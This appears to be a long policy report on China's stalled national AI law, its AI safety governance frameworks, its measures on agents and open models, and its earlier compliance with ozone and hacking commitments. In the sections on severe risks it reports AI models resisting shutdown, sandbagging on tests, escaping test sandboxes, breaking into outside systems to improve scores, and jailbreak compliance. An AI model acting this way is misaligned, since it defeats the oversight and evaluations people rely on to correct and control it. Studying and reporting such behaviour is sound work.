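Officials spoke about the law more often in 2026, and their language grew firmer during the year. On 9 March the head of the legislature, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026)). Xu Anbiao, a Standing Committee member, told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese edition of Global Times, that AI legislation was difficult for every country because lawmakers had to balance regulation against protecting the industry. On 12 March Justice Minister He Rong said China would "accelerate research" on an AI law, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

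Both yearly plans came out on 11 May. On 27 May the vice justice minister, Wu Zeng, included comprehensive AI legislation in the government's work for the year, but still described that work as "research".

On 31 July Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, promised to speed up the legislative process for "the AI law" (Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026)). The Politburo had already called for a better system of AI governance at a meeting that month. Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's report, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, adds that he spoke about AI's effects on jobs and income distribution. The CAC's rules barely cover these subjects, apart from the clause on delivery workers.

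On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang said the government would first review what China had learned from regulating AI. It would also work on separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and on safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. Neither Jiang nor Wang gave a date for a draft.

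### Who is writing the law?

At the end of 2024, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was leading work on the law and had produced a "framework draft", a committee of the legislature disclosed (Changhao (2025), in *February 2025*). A year earlier, the same committee had described only preliminary research by State Council agencies, especially on privacy and liability for harm (Changhao (2024), in *January 2024*). The committee's report for 2025 gave no meaningful update, according to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

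No later public statement confirms that MOST is still in charge. The justice ministry's announcements are little evidence of who is, since the ministry coordinates the State Council's legislation in every field. The NDRC's announcements are more suggestive. In July 2026 it led the release of an action plan on international AI cooperation, which covers data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026)). It also speaks for "AI Plus", the programme to spread AI through the economy (China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026)).

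The NDRC may have taken over drafting the law, or it may be coordinating while MOST continues to write it. NDRC officials made both promises at news conferences about the wider economy, where they routinely discuss other ministries' work. The statements are therefore better evidence that the NDRC has become a leading voice on AI policy than that it controls the text.

### The scholars' drafts

The framework draft is not public, but several groups of scholars have published complete proposals. None has official standing. They matter because some of the scholars also advise the government, and because drafting a complete proposal meant answering questions that official plans leave open.

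A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, published its Model Law in August 2023, two months after the State Council's plan. The first version, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), proposed a national AI office, which would have been a new lead regulator above the agencies that already divide the work. Companies would need a licence to develop or provide AI on a "negative list" of high-risk products and services. For everything else, they would only have to register. The second version, in April 2024, kept this split between licensing and registration to spare most of the industry heavy compliance costs, according to Akin Gump.

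The negative list would change who needs permission. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company trains only for its own use, but a licence that covered development could apply to the powerful ones. Many harmless chatbots would only need to register.

A group led by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, law professors in Beijing and Xi'an, wrote the competing draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It would put stricter duties on "critical AI", which includes systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's rights, and foundation models above a certain size or level of use. The size test would cover models because of what they might be able to do, even before anyone had listed a dangerous use.

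Zhang and Yang's draft also sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse of AI. It would allow training on copyrighted material in most cases and protect works that people make with AI's help. The Interim Measures had left open whether such training was allowed, so the draft would give developers much more legal certainty but leave authors somewhat worse off.

The second version of the Model Law would reduce or remove liability for people who provide open-source AI for free, if they could show that they had proper safety and compliance measures. That would give open-source developers the guidance that the Interim Measures lack, but someone harmed by a modified model could still struggle to find someone to sue, since the person who modified it may be anonymous or abroad.

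In 2024 a law journal invited drafters of both proposals and a researcher from the MIIT's think tank to a written symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*. The editors found that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Zhang Linghan's article that year, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, recommended a law of general principles aimed mainly at promoting development, with the details to follow in stages. Such a law would be easier to pass than a full code but would leave many of the hard choices to the agencies.

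Zhejiang University added its own proposal in October 2026. Caixin covered it under a headline about how the law should draw boundaries for AI, a question the Model Law had addressed three years earlier.

### What filled the gap

The legislature's main step so far has been to add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment had its second reading in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes provisions to support basic research, algorithms and AI infrastructure, improve ethical standards, monitor risks more closely and strengthen safety regulation. The legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, linked the changes to the growth of AI and the need for healthy and orderly development (China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025)).

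These tasks for the state give later AI rules a clearer basis in national law, but they do not settle which agency leads, which models need a licence or who pays for harm. The higher fines in the same amendment probably matter more to companies.

The amendment was also convenient because changes to the Cybersecurity Law were already among the 79 nearly ready bills in the five-year plan of 2023. Lawmakers could add AI to that bill without waiting for MOST's draft or deciding who would enforce a separate law.

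The Supreme People's Court took up liability on 7 September 2026, when it published an opinion of 24 articles on civil disputes over AI. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the opinion covers deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots' false statements. The court applied the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law to these cases, including the use of someone's face or voice without consent.

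In May, Liu Guixiang, a senior judge on the court, promised better judicial rules on AI and data property over the next five years (Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026)). The court issued its opinion on liability within four months. Privacy and liability were also the two subjects State Council agencies were researching for the AI law in 2023, so the court has made that part of the law less urgent.

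A court opinion of this kind mainly helps people who sue after something has gone wrong. A person whose cloned voice appears in an advert now has clearer grounds for a claim. But no court opinion can require a developer to test a model before training a larger one, or give a regulator power to inspect a laboratory. And when a harm is slight but affects millions of people, few of them will find a lawsuit worthwhile.

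Local legislatures have started to fill other parts of the gap. In July 2026 Xiamen and Hangzhou asked for comments on draft regulations, both with "promotion" of the AI industry in their titles. The state magazine *Liaowang*, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), presents local laws as a way to explore solutions before the country adopts more forward-looking safety rules. Wang and colleagues find that rules on self-driving cars and financial AI also grew out of local trials that later informed national standards. But cities competing for AI companies may be better places to test subsidies than strict safety duties.

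### Why has it taken so long?

Rivalry between agencies over who would be in charge is a plausible reason the law has not passed. When the CAC writes a rule and other agencies sign it, each agency keeps its existing powers, but a law with a lead regulator would take some of those powers away. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists an unclear regulator among five problems with AI legislation in China. The division of roles also fits this explanation, since MOST was writing the law, the CAC approves chatbots and the NDRC now makes the international promises.

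The proposed Digital Economy Promotion Law has had similar trouble. In May 2024 a committee of the legislature began drafting it with 18 other agencies, including the CAC, the MIIT and the National Data Administration. Changhao reported that the committee promised to submit it "as soon as possible". The bill does not appear by name in the Standing Committee's plan for 2026. So two broad laws that cut across many agencies have stalled, as fragmented authoritarianism would predict.

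There is still no direct evidence for the rivalry explanation. No agency has publicly objected to another's draft of the AI law, and a law on such a broad subject could be slow to write even if everyone agreed. The CAC might also gain from such a law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts an interview with two prominent law scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, recommends moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking legislation. That would give the CAC's approval system a firmer legal basis.

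There is more public evidence of a fear of slowing the industry. Official plans stopped referring to an "AI law" and began to use "healthy development". In 2025 delegates to the legislature proposed a law that would support innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies (Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025)). A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, warns that anxiety about every possible risk could lead lawmakers to regulate too early and too strictly. Xu and Zhang similarly worry about treating everything as a security issue.

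Concern for the industry explains the law's probable content better than its delay. If leaders wanted above all to help companies, they could have passed a law full of subsidies and legal protections, like the one the delegates proposed. The same concern did not stop the agencies from adding fines and a ban on virtual partners for minors to the companion rules. Officials may worry more about a law because it is harder to correct. The CAC can revise a department rule with a few co-signers, but only the legislature could fix an unworkable duty in a law.

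Officials and their advisers say China deliberately starts with small rules. Zhi, interviewed by Chen (2026) for *Legal Daily* in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, describes AI policy as starting with "small, fast, flexible" legislation, followed by rules on particular problems and then a more complete system. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang Hongyu, a legislative official, has also argued for a tailored approach. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends "moving fast in small steps", because the wider effects of many new technologies take years to become visible.

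This preference goes beyond AI. At the news conference that covered AI legislation, Wu praised small, fast lawmaking in fields from food safety to cruise ships (Huanqiu's report, 2026). In 2025 regulators rejected an early law on the low-altitude economy, meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. They told the legislature that the industry was still changing and that other countries had little experience to copy, as Changhao reported, and they preferred lower-level regulations for urgent needs. Their advice fits a real policy, but it also served their own interest, because lower-level rules leave agencies more control than a law does.

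The main weakness of this explanation is that it does not fit the record from 2023. If the government had always intended to start with small rules, the State Council would have had little reason to schedule a draft AI law before the agencies had issued the Interim Measures. More likely, officials first wanted a law quickly, then found it hard to write and saw that department rules were dealing with the most pressing problems. The preference for small rules would then explain why the delay caused so little alarm in 2025, but not how the delay began.

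Each explanation implies a different kind of draft. If the government is following a planned sequence, the draft should largely collect existing duties, such as registration, labelling and security assessments. Wang Ruomeng's promise to review past experience suggests that it will. If rivalry between agencies is the main obstacle, the draft should be vague about the lead regulator or give every agency responsibility "within its own duties". If the main obstacle is fear of harming the industry, the draft should include plenty of support for companies and few new penalties.

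The Standing Committee's 2027 plan will be an early sign of whether the current legislature will pass an AI law. A bill usually needs two or three readings, months apart, and the current term ends in 2028. If the 2027 plan still lists AI only as a preparatory project, the next legislature will probably have to pass the law.

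## Rules for loss of control and other severe risks

The scholars' drafts of a national AI law would regulate some models based on what they might be able to do. Until such a law passes, China relies mainly on guidance to deal with the most severe dangers, such as AI escaping human control ("loss of control") or helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The standard for chatbots, GB/T 45654, includes no test for any of these dangers.

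### The three safety frameworks

TC260, the committee that wrote the chatbot standard, has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was a response to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. Each version lists risks and suggests countermeasures.

| Subject | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
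|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; humans should keep the final decision | Some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden abilities and escaped from tests |
| Weapons and catastrophe | AI could help non-experts make weapons | Developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training | Calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks |
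| Agents | No separate section | No separate section | Own risk category and an appendix on managing the risks |
| Open models | Not treated as a major risk | Flaws spread to later products; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the wording on loss of control through the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first version, from 2024, TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out a self-aware AI competing with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

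The 2025 version is more practical. It warns that terrorists could use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its countermeasures include leaving such material out of training data and building "circuit breakers" that let people stop a system in an emergency. Outsiders can't easily check what has been left out of training data, and the ordinary biology that a useful model needs overlaps with the dangerous kind. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official explainer, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily.

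TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some loss-of-control risks as already present. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately underperformed when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve a score. It does not name the models. The preface also raises the question of whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

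The third version describes four kinds of risk from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent may have more access than it needs, misinterpret its goal or be redirected by an attacker, use a tool that someone has tampered with, or rely on a corrupted memory. Most of these risks resemble older problems in computer security, so engineers can test for them. The section on cyberattacks adds a less familiar risk, that an agent doing a legitimate task will attack another system without being told to.

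None of the framework's three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. Model filing gives GB/T 45654 practical force, but no approval procedure does the same for the framework.

Officials also lack some of the tests they would need. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needs regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Wang's centre helped write version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

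One principle in version 3.0 of the framework closely follows a speech by Xi. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, quotes his call in July 2026 for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework repeated the list two months later, in the same order. Sheehan had found little sign that Xi influenced the early AI rules. On severe risks, the leadership has at least supplied the wording, although officials may have drafted both the speech and the framework.

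### From guidance to working measures

Several agencies have started turning these concerns into more specific measures, with very different legal force.

| Measure | Issued or announced by | Binding on companies? | Tests or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Guidance; cannot create fines | None named in The Straits Times' September report |
| Safety benchmark, July 2026 | A research centre under the MIIT | No | Still recruiting partners when announced |
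| National emergency plan, revised in 2025 | Party Central Committee and State Council | Mainly directs officials | Sets no test for models |
| Life-cycle safety standards, November 2026 | NDRC | Not yet written when announced | None possible yet |

The opinions on agents bear most directly on loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* argues that regulators now treat agents as a separate subject rather than as another application of language models. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The opinions also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

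Reuters describes these as requirements, but opinions rank below department rules and cannot create penalties. An official who wanted to punish a company for a runaway agent would need another legal basis, such as the Cybersecurity Law. That could work if the agent had broken into a network or leaked personal data, but it would be harder if the developer had merely failed to build a reliable way to stop the agent.

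The MIIT's benchmark has less to do with severe risks than its timing suggests. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports that the ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was looking for companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will use automated attacks and human reviewers to check for false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

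The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654. If the list is also the same, the benchmark won't cover dangerous capabilities. Its jailbreak tests could still be useful, because a safeguard against helping with a weapon does little good if a simple prompt can bypass it.

Emergency planning has a higher political rank but requires less of developers. The revised national emergency plan includes AI security among the risks it covers. Such a plan mostly helps people respond after something has gone wrong. It does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and a model that anyone can download is difficult to recall.

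The NDRC has promised safety standards but has not yet issued them. Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng announced them together with ethical guidelines and faster legislation. "Life-cycle" standards could cover training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures largely do not regulate, but they could also be another set of recommended documents. Their effect will depend heavily on whether they are mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T), and on whether an official must check compliance before training or release.

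### Open models

China's best developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. On 16 July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard. The next day Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source and also warned about the speed of AI's progress, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

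The frameworks identify the risks of open models more clearly than they explain what to do about them. Version 2.0 proposed to deal with defects spreading from open models by strengthening assessment, an answer that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 explains the underlying problem well, which is that a company cannot restore safeguards that someone has removed from a downloaded copy. Alongside this, TC260 describes the faults of closed models, such as opaque rules that outsiders cannot audit.

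Chinese developers argue that openness also helps defenders, and an incident in July supports them. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents. More restricted American models had been less useful. The other side of the argument gained an example a month later, when Kimi K3 bypassed the isolated environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

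Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is probably right about the leadership's overall attitude, but it assumes that someone reviewed each release for severe risks and approved it. The Interim Measures require approval for public services but set out no clear procedure for posting a model online. Officials may have judged the models safe, but it is also possible that no one was responsible for assessing them.

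Since then the government has introduced new AI export controls. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, concluded in October that the controls did not mean the end of open models.

### What companies promise and what tests have found

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed AI safety commitments. An industry alliance linked to the MIIT's think tank organised the commitments. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. The commitments are voluntary, and breaking them carries no legal penalty.

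The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI went further in July 2025 with a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and its "red lines" mark dangers that developers should not accept.

The same month, the laboratory tested recent leading models against these thresholds in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. None crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the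 yellow line. These results are too old to show that models as capable as Kimi K3 are safe.

Foreign governments have run tests too. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The test measured how often the models complied, not how much their answers would help a real attacker. The centre had a national interest in the comparison, but small design choices are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

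Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier risks by testing AI models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform only weeks earlier, so changes to the tests may explain some of the increase. Even so, a rise in risk is consistent with what the British institute found with Kimi K3.

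State-affiliated testing has concentrated on more ordinary faults. The MIIT's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has a safety benchmark with topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". But the benchmark's May 2025 update reported only on false statements, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. All fifteen models tested made things up more than 10% of the time. The academy's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) concedes that testing AI for safety is harder than testing conventional software and data systems.

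Some companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter. Staged release is one of the few precautions that still works for an open model, because a developer can stop before publishing the files.

### How four agencies define the danger

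The CAC has the broadest definition of AI risk. The framework it guides covers risks from prohibited content to AI that escapes its developers' control. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology. However, the CAC's binding rules still mostly govern content the public sees.

The MIIT treats safety largely as a matter of product quality. Its research centre wants a common testing platform to help industry comply, and its think tank ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that this method makes data leaks from chatbots a medium priority and loss of control "medium-low". The think tank still recommends long-term monitoring for loss of control because the harm would be very severe. But if models are already resisting shutdown and escaping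 from tests, as version 3.0 describes, a ranking based on low likelihood is out of date.

The Ministry of State Security sees hostile use of AI as the main danger. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's magazine listing six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen wrote that enemies could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, and that foreign spies were using it to collect secrets. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as potential threats to China's critical infrastructure. This focus on hostile actors does not easily cover the risk of a Chinese model deceiving its own developers.

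The NDRC has presented safety standards as one part of a legal system that also covers data, computing power and important uses of AI. Because it is responsible for spreading AI through the economy, it has a reason to prefer safety rules that make businesses confident enough to adopt AI, and to resist any that would slow adoption.

So far the agencies seem to be dividing the work more than competing for it. The CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued the opinions on agents together, and the CAC gave the security minister space in its magazine. The MIIT's benchmark also seems to borrow the CAC's list of risks. But there are some signs of competition. The MIIT's centre justified its benchmark by arguing that existing frameworks do not meet current needs. Chen also called for closer coordination between departments and for a platform to supervise AI security, according to China Daily's *Minister calls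 for AI risk control system* (2026). Several agencies could claim the right to run such a platform.

The agencies may yet come into conflict over severe risks. Guidance on these risks does not yet give any of them licences to grant, fines to collect or a large budget to spend, so they have few of the tangible stakes that Lieberthal thought bargaining needs. A compulsory test for dangerous capabilities would give whoever ran it power over every leading developer, and the four agencies' different definitions would then matter much more.

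### Binding rules or a secondary concern?

Sheehan and Singer make a good case that China could turn the frameworks into binding requirements faster than the United States could its own voluntary guidance. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that standards plans that winter included frontier risks. Some standards on TC260's list, including the one on labels, soon took effect. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

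There is political support for going further. Xi has called for laws and emergency systems, and the security minister and the NDRC both want faster legislation. The opinions on agents already cover one severe risk in more detail than any earlier policy document. China has moved from guidance to binding rules before, with recommendation algorithms.

The successful examples all concern content, which weakens this case. Labels help officials control false information, which the Party cared about long before runaway AI became a concern. On severe risks, TC260 has also moved in the other direction, leaving its 2024 warning about dangerous capabilities out of the national standard for chatbots. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect content control to remain the main driver of binding rules, and wrote in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk.

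Later events mostly support that ranking. Version 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority", and the leadership still promotes open models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Chinese officials dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". Officials could reject a slowdown and still want strict safety tests, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable. But a government that believed the danger was grave and near would probably have required at least one test for it by now.

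The cycle of tighter and looser control that Singer and Sheehan use to explain earlier AI policy offers little guidance here. After DeepSeek's success, they saw confidence in technology rising while the economy stayed weak, and the two pulled policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

The first binding rule on severe risks will most likely cover agents. A badly behaved agent can already leak data, damage a network or spend someone's money, so the CAC, the MIIT and the security ministry all have ordinary reasons to regulate agents. Businesses also need some assurance before they trust agents with valuable work. No comparable group of users is demanding protection from biological misuse or self-replication, and few Chinese institutions have the skills to test for them.

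A rule on agents could still miss the most dangerous stage, which is testing. The escapes that version 3.0 describes happened during testing, and the Interim Measures exempt it. Unless a new law or standard applies inside the laboratory, a Chinese developer could run a model for months without having to show it to a regulator, even if the model were capable of escaping.

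## Two earlier Chinese promises: ozone-destroying gases and commercial hacking

A foreign government that asks China to keep a dangerous AI model under control has to rely on what happens inside a Chinese laboratory. Other countries have already had to rely on Chinese factories and intelligence services in this way, and two of China's promises left enough evidence for outsiders to check whether China kept them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, China agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam. In September 2015, Xi promised President Barack Obama that China would not hack companies for commercial gain.

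### How scientists found the gas

The treaty required all countries to end CFC production by 2010, and they had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but less each year as the stock runs down, so scientists expected the concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast.

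A change in the atmosphere could have caused this, because CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratosphere and the winds that carry it there vary. But two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if more gas were entering the air in the north. And at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the autumn air that brings industrial gases from eastern Asia also contained extra CFC-11, which it had not done before 2013. A simple model gave an increase in emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that winds might explain up to half of that. Montzka and colleagues thought unreported production was the most likely source.

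In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the gas to eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains the method. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure passing pollution plumes, and computer models use weather data to work out where each plume came from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the worldwide increase, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest is still unknown because few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa or South America.

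The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, had also traced CFC-11 to China in 2018, by buying foam ingredients from Chinese suppliers online and testing them. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) sets out the group's explanation of why manufacturers would go back to an obsolete gas. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and the next year it began phasing out the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. The legal chemical became more expensive, and some small manufacturers secretly switched back. If the EIA is right, China's effort to comply with one part of the treaty gave manufacturers more reason to violate another.

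### From denial to inspections

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation said that early checks did not support the report by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and condemned its "baseless accusations". But within weeks, according to the EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London reported that inspectors had found CFC-11 at one of the 19 companies the EIA had named, with six still under investigation, and had uncovered two other businesses making CFCs.

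The environment ministry then ran a national campaign, sending its own inspectors and asking local authorities to conduct "self-checks", as Reuters (2018) reported. Between August and October officials inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and closed two production sites holding 29.9 tonnes. At the next treaty meeting, in November, China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". The ministry ran a second campaign in the summer of 2019. It also gave inspectors portable detectors, paid rewards for tips and wrote new testing standards. In 2024 the State Council raised the penalties. Yang, who attended the July meeting, finds that China eventually did everything the EIA had recommended. China also invited the group to Beijing.

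Emissions fell quickly. The table gives estimates from two 2021 papers, one led by Montzka and the other by Sunyoung Park, as summarised in *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase, 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
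| During it, 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |
| Estimated rise | 13 ± 7 | 7 ± 4 |
| Estimated fall | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

Emissions clearly fell in eastern China, mostly in Shandong and Hebei, and the region accounted for 60% of the worldwide fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The correction may not have been complete, because emissions in 2019 could still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would have expected without the illegal production. Some of that excess would be gas leaking from foam that builders had already installed.

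It is harder to say how much of the fall the inspections caused. Evidence from two related gases, one a raw material for CFC-11 and the other usually made alongside it, suggests that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first scientific paper appeared in May 2018. The plants that officials found also look too small. Clare Perry of the EIA told Cooling Post that three modest sites could not account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's technical experts thought someone was making. Either the larger producers shut down before inspectors arrived, or officials never named them. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that a Chinese industry association still called significant use of CFC-11 in the country "impossible" in May 2019.

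The breach was local in that small private businesses committed it, and there is no sign that Beijing approved. It is unknown whether local officials protected them. Yang blames the system of control more than the officials. China had about 50 licensed producers of ozone-depleting chemicals and inspected them often, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms, and the CFC-11 was hidden in a ready-mixed ingredient that inspectors had no equipment to test. A lack of capacity largely caused this implementation gap. But the authorities did know of some cases. Hou gives official figures of 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized. These evidently did not lead anyone to suspect a wider trade.

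### A second gas with no explanation yet

China's record on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is less reassuring. The gas is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and China generated 79% of the reported world total in 2023. Since accepting the treaty's Kigali Amendment in 2021, China has had to destroy it as far as practicable. China reported national emissions of 900 tonnes in 2023. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates from air measurements that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 tonnes, plus or minus 700.

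That is well below the 2019 peak of about 8,000 tonnes, but six times what China reported. The cause is unknown. Factories may destroy less than they claim, or there may be a source nobody has identified. The worldwide gap between reported and measured emissions was negligible until 2014. For part of that time, an international carbon-credit scheme paid for HFC-23 to be destroyed, mostly in China, and verified that it was. That suggests the checks mattered, though Yang notes that the payments also gave factories an incentive to produce extra HFC-23 just to destroy it.

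In September 2026 a vice environment minister announced that China had exceeded its Kigali targets (Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026)). The figures covered the production and use of this family of gases, which is a separate duty, so they do not settle the question about HFC-23. In November the treaty's members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

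### The 2015 promise on hacking

Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. The promise covered theft for economic gain but not ordinary spying on governments. Either side could also use the word "knowingly" to defend itself if a contractor or a junior officer was caught.

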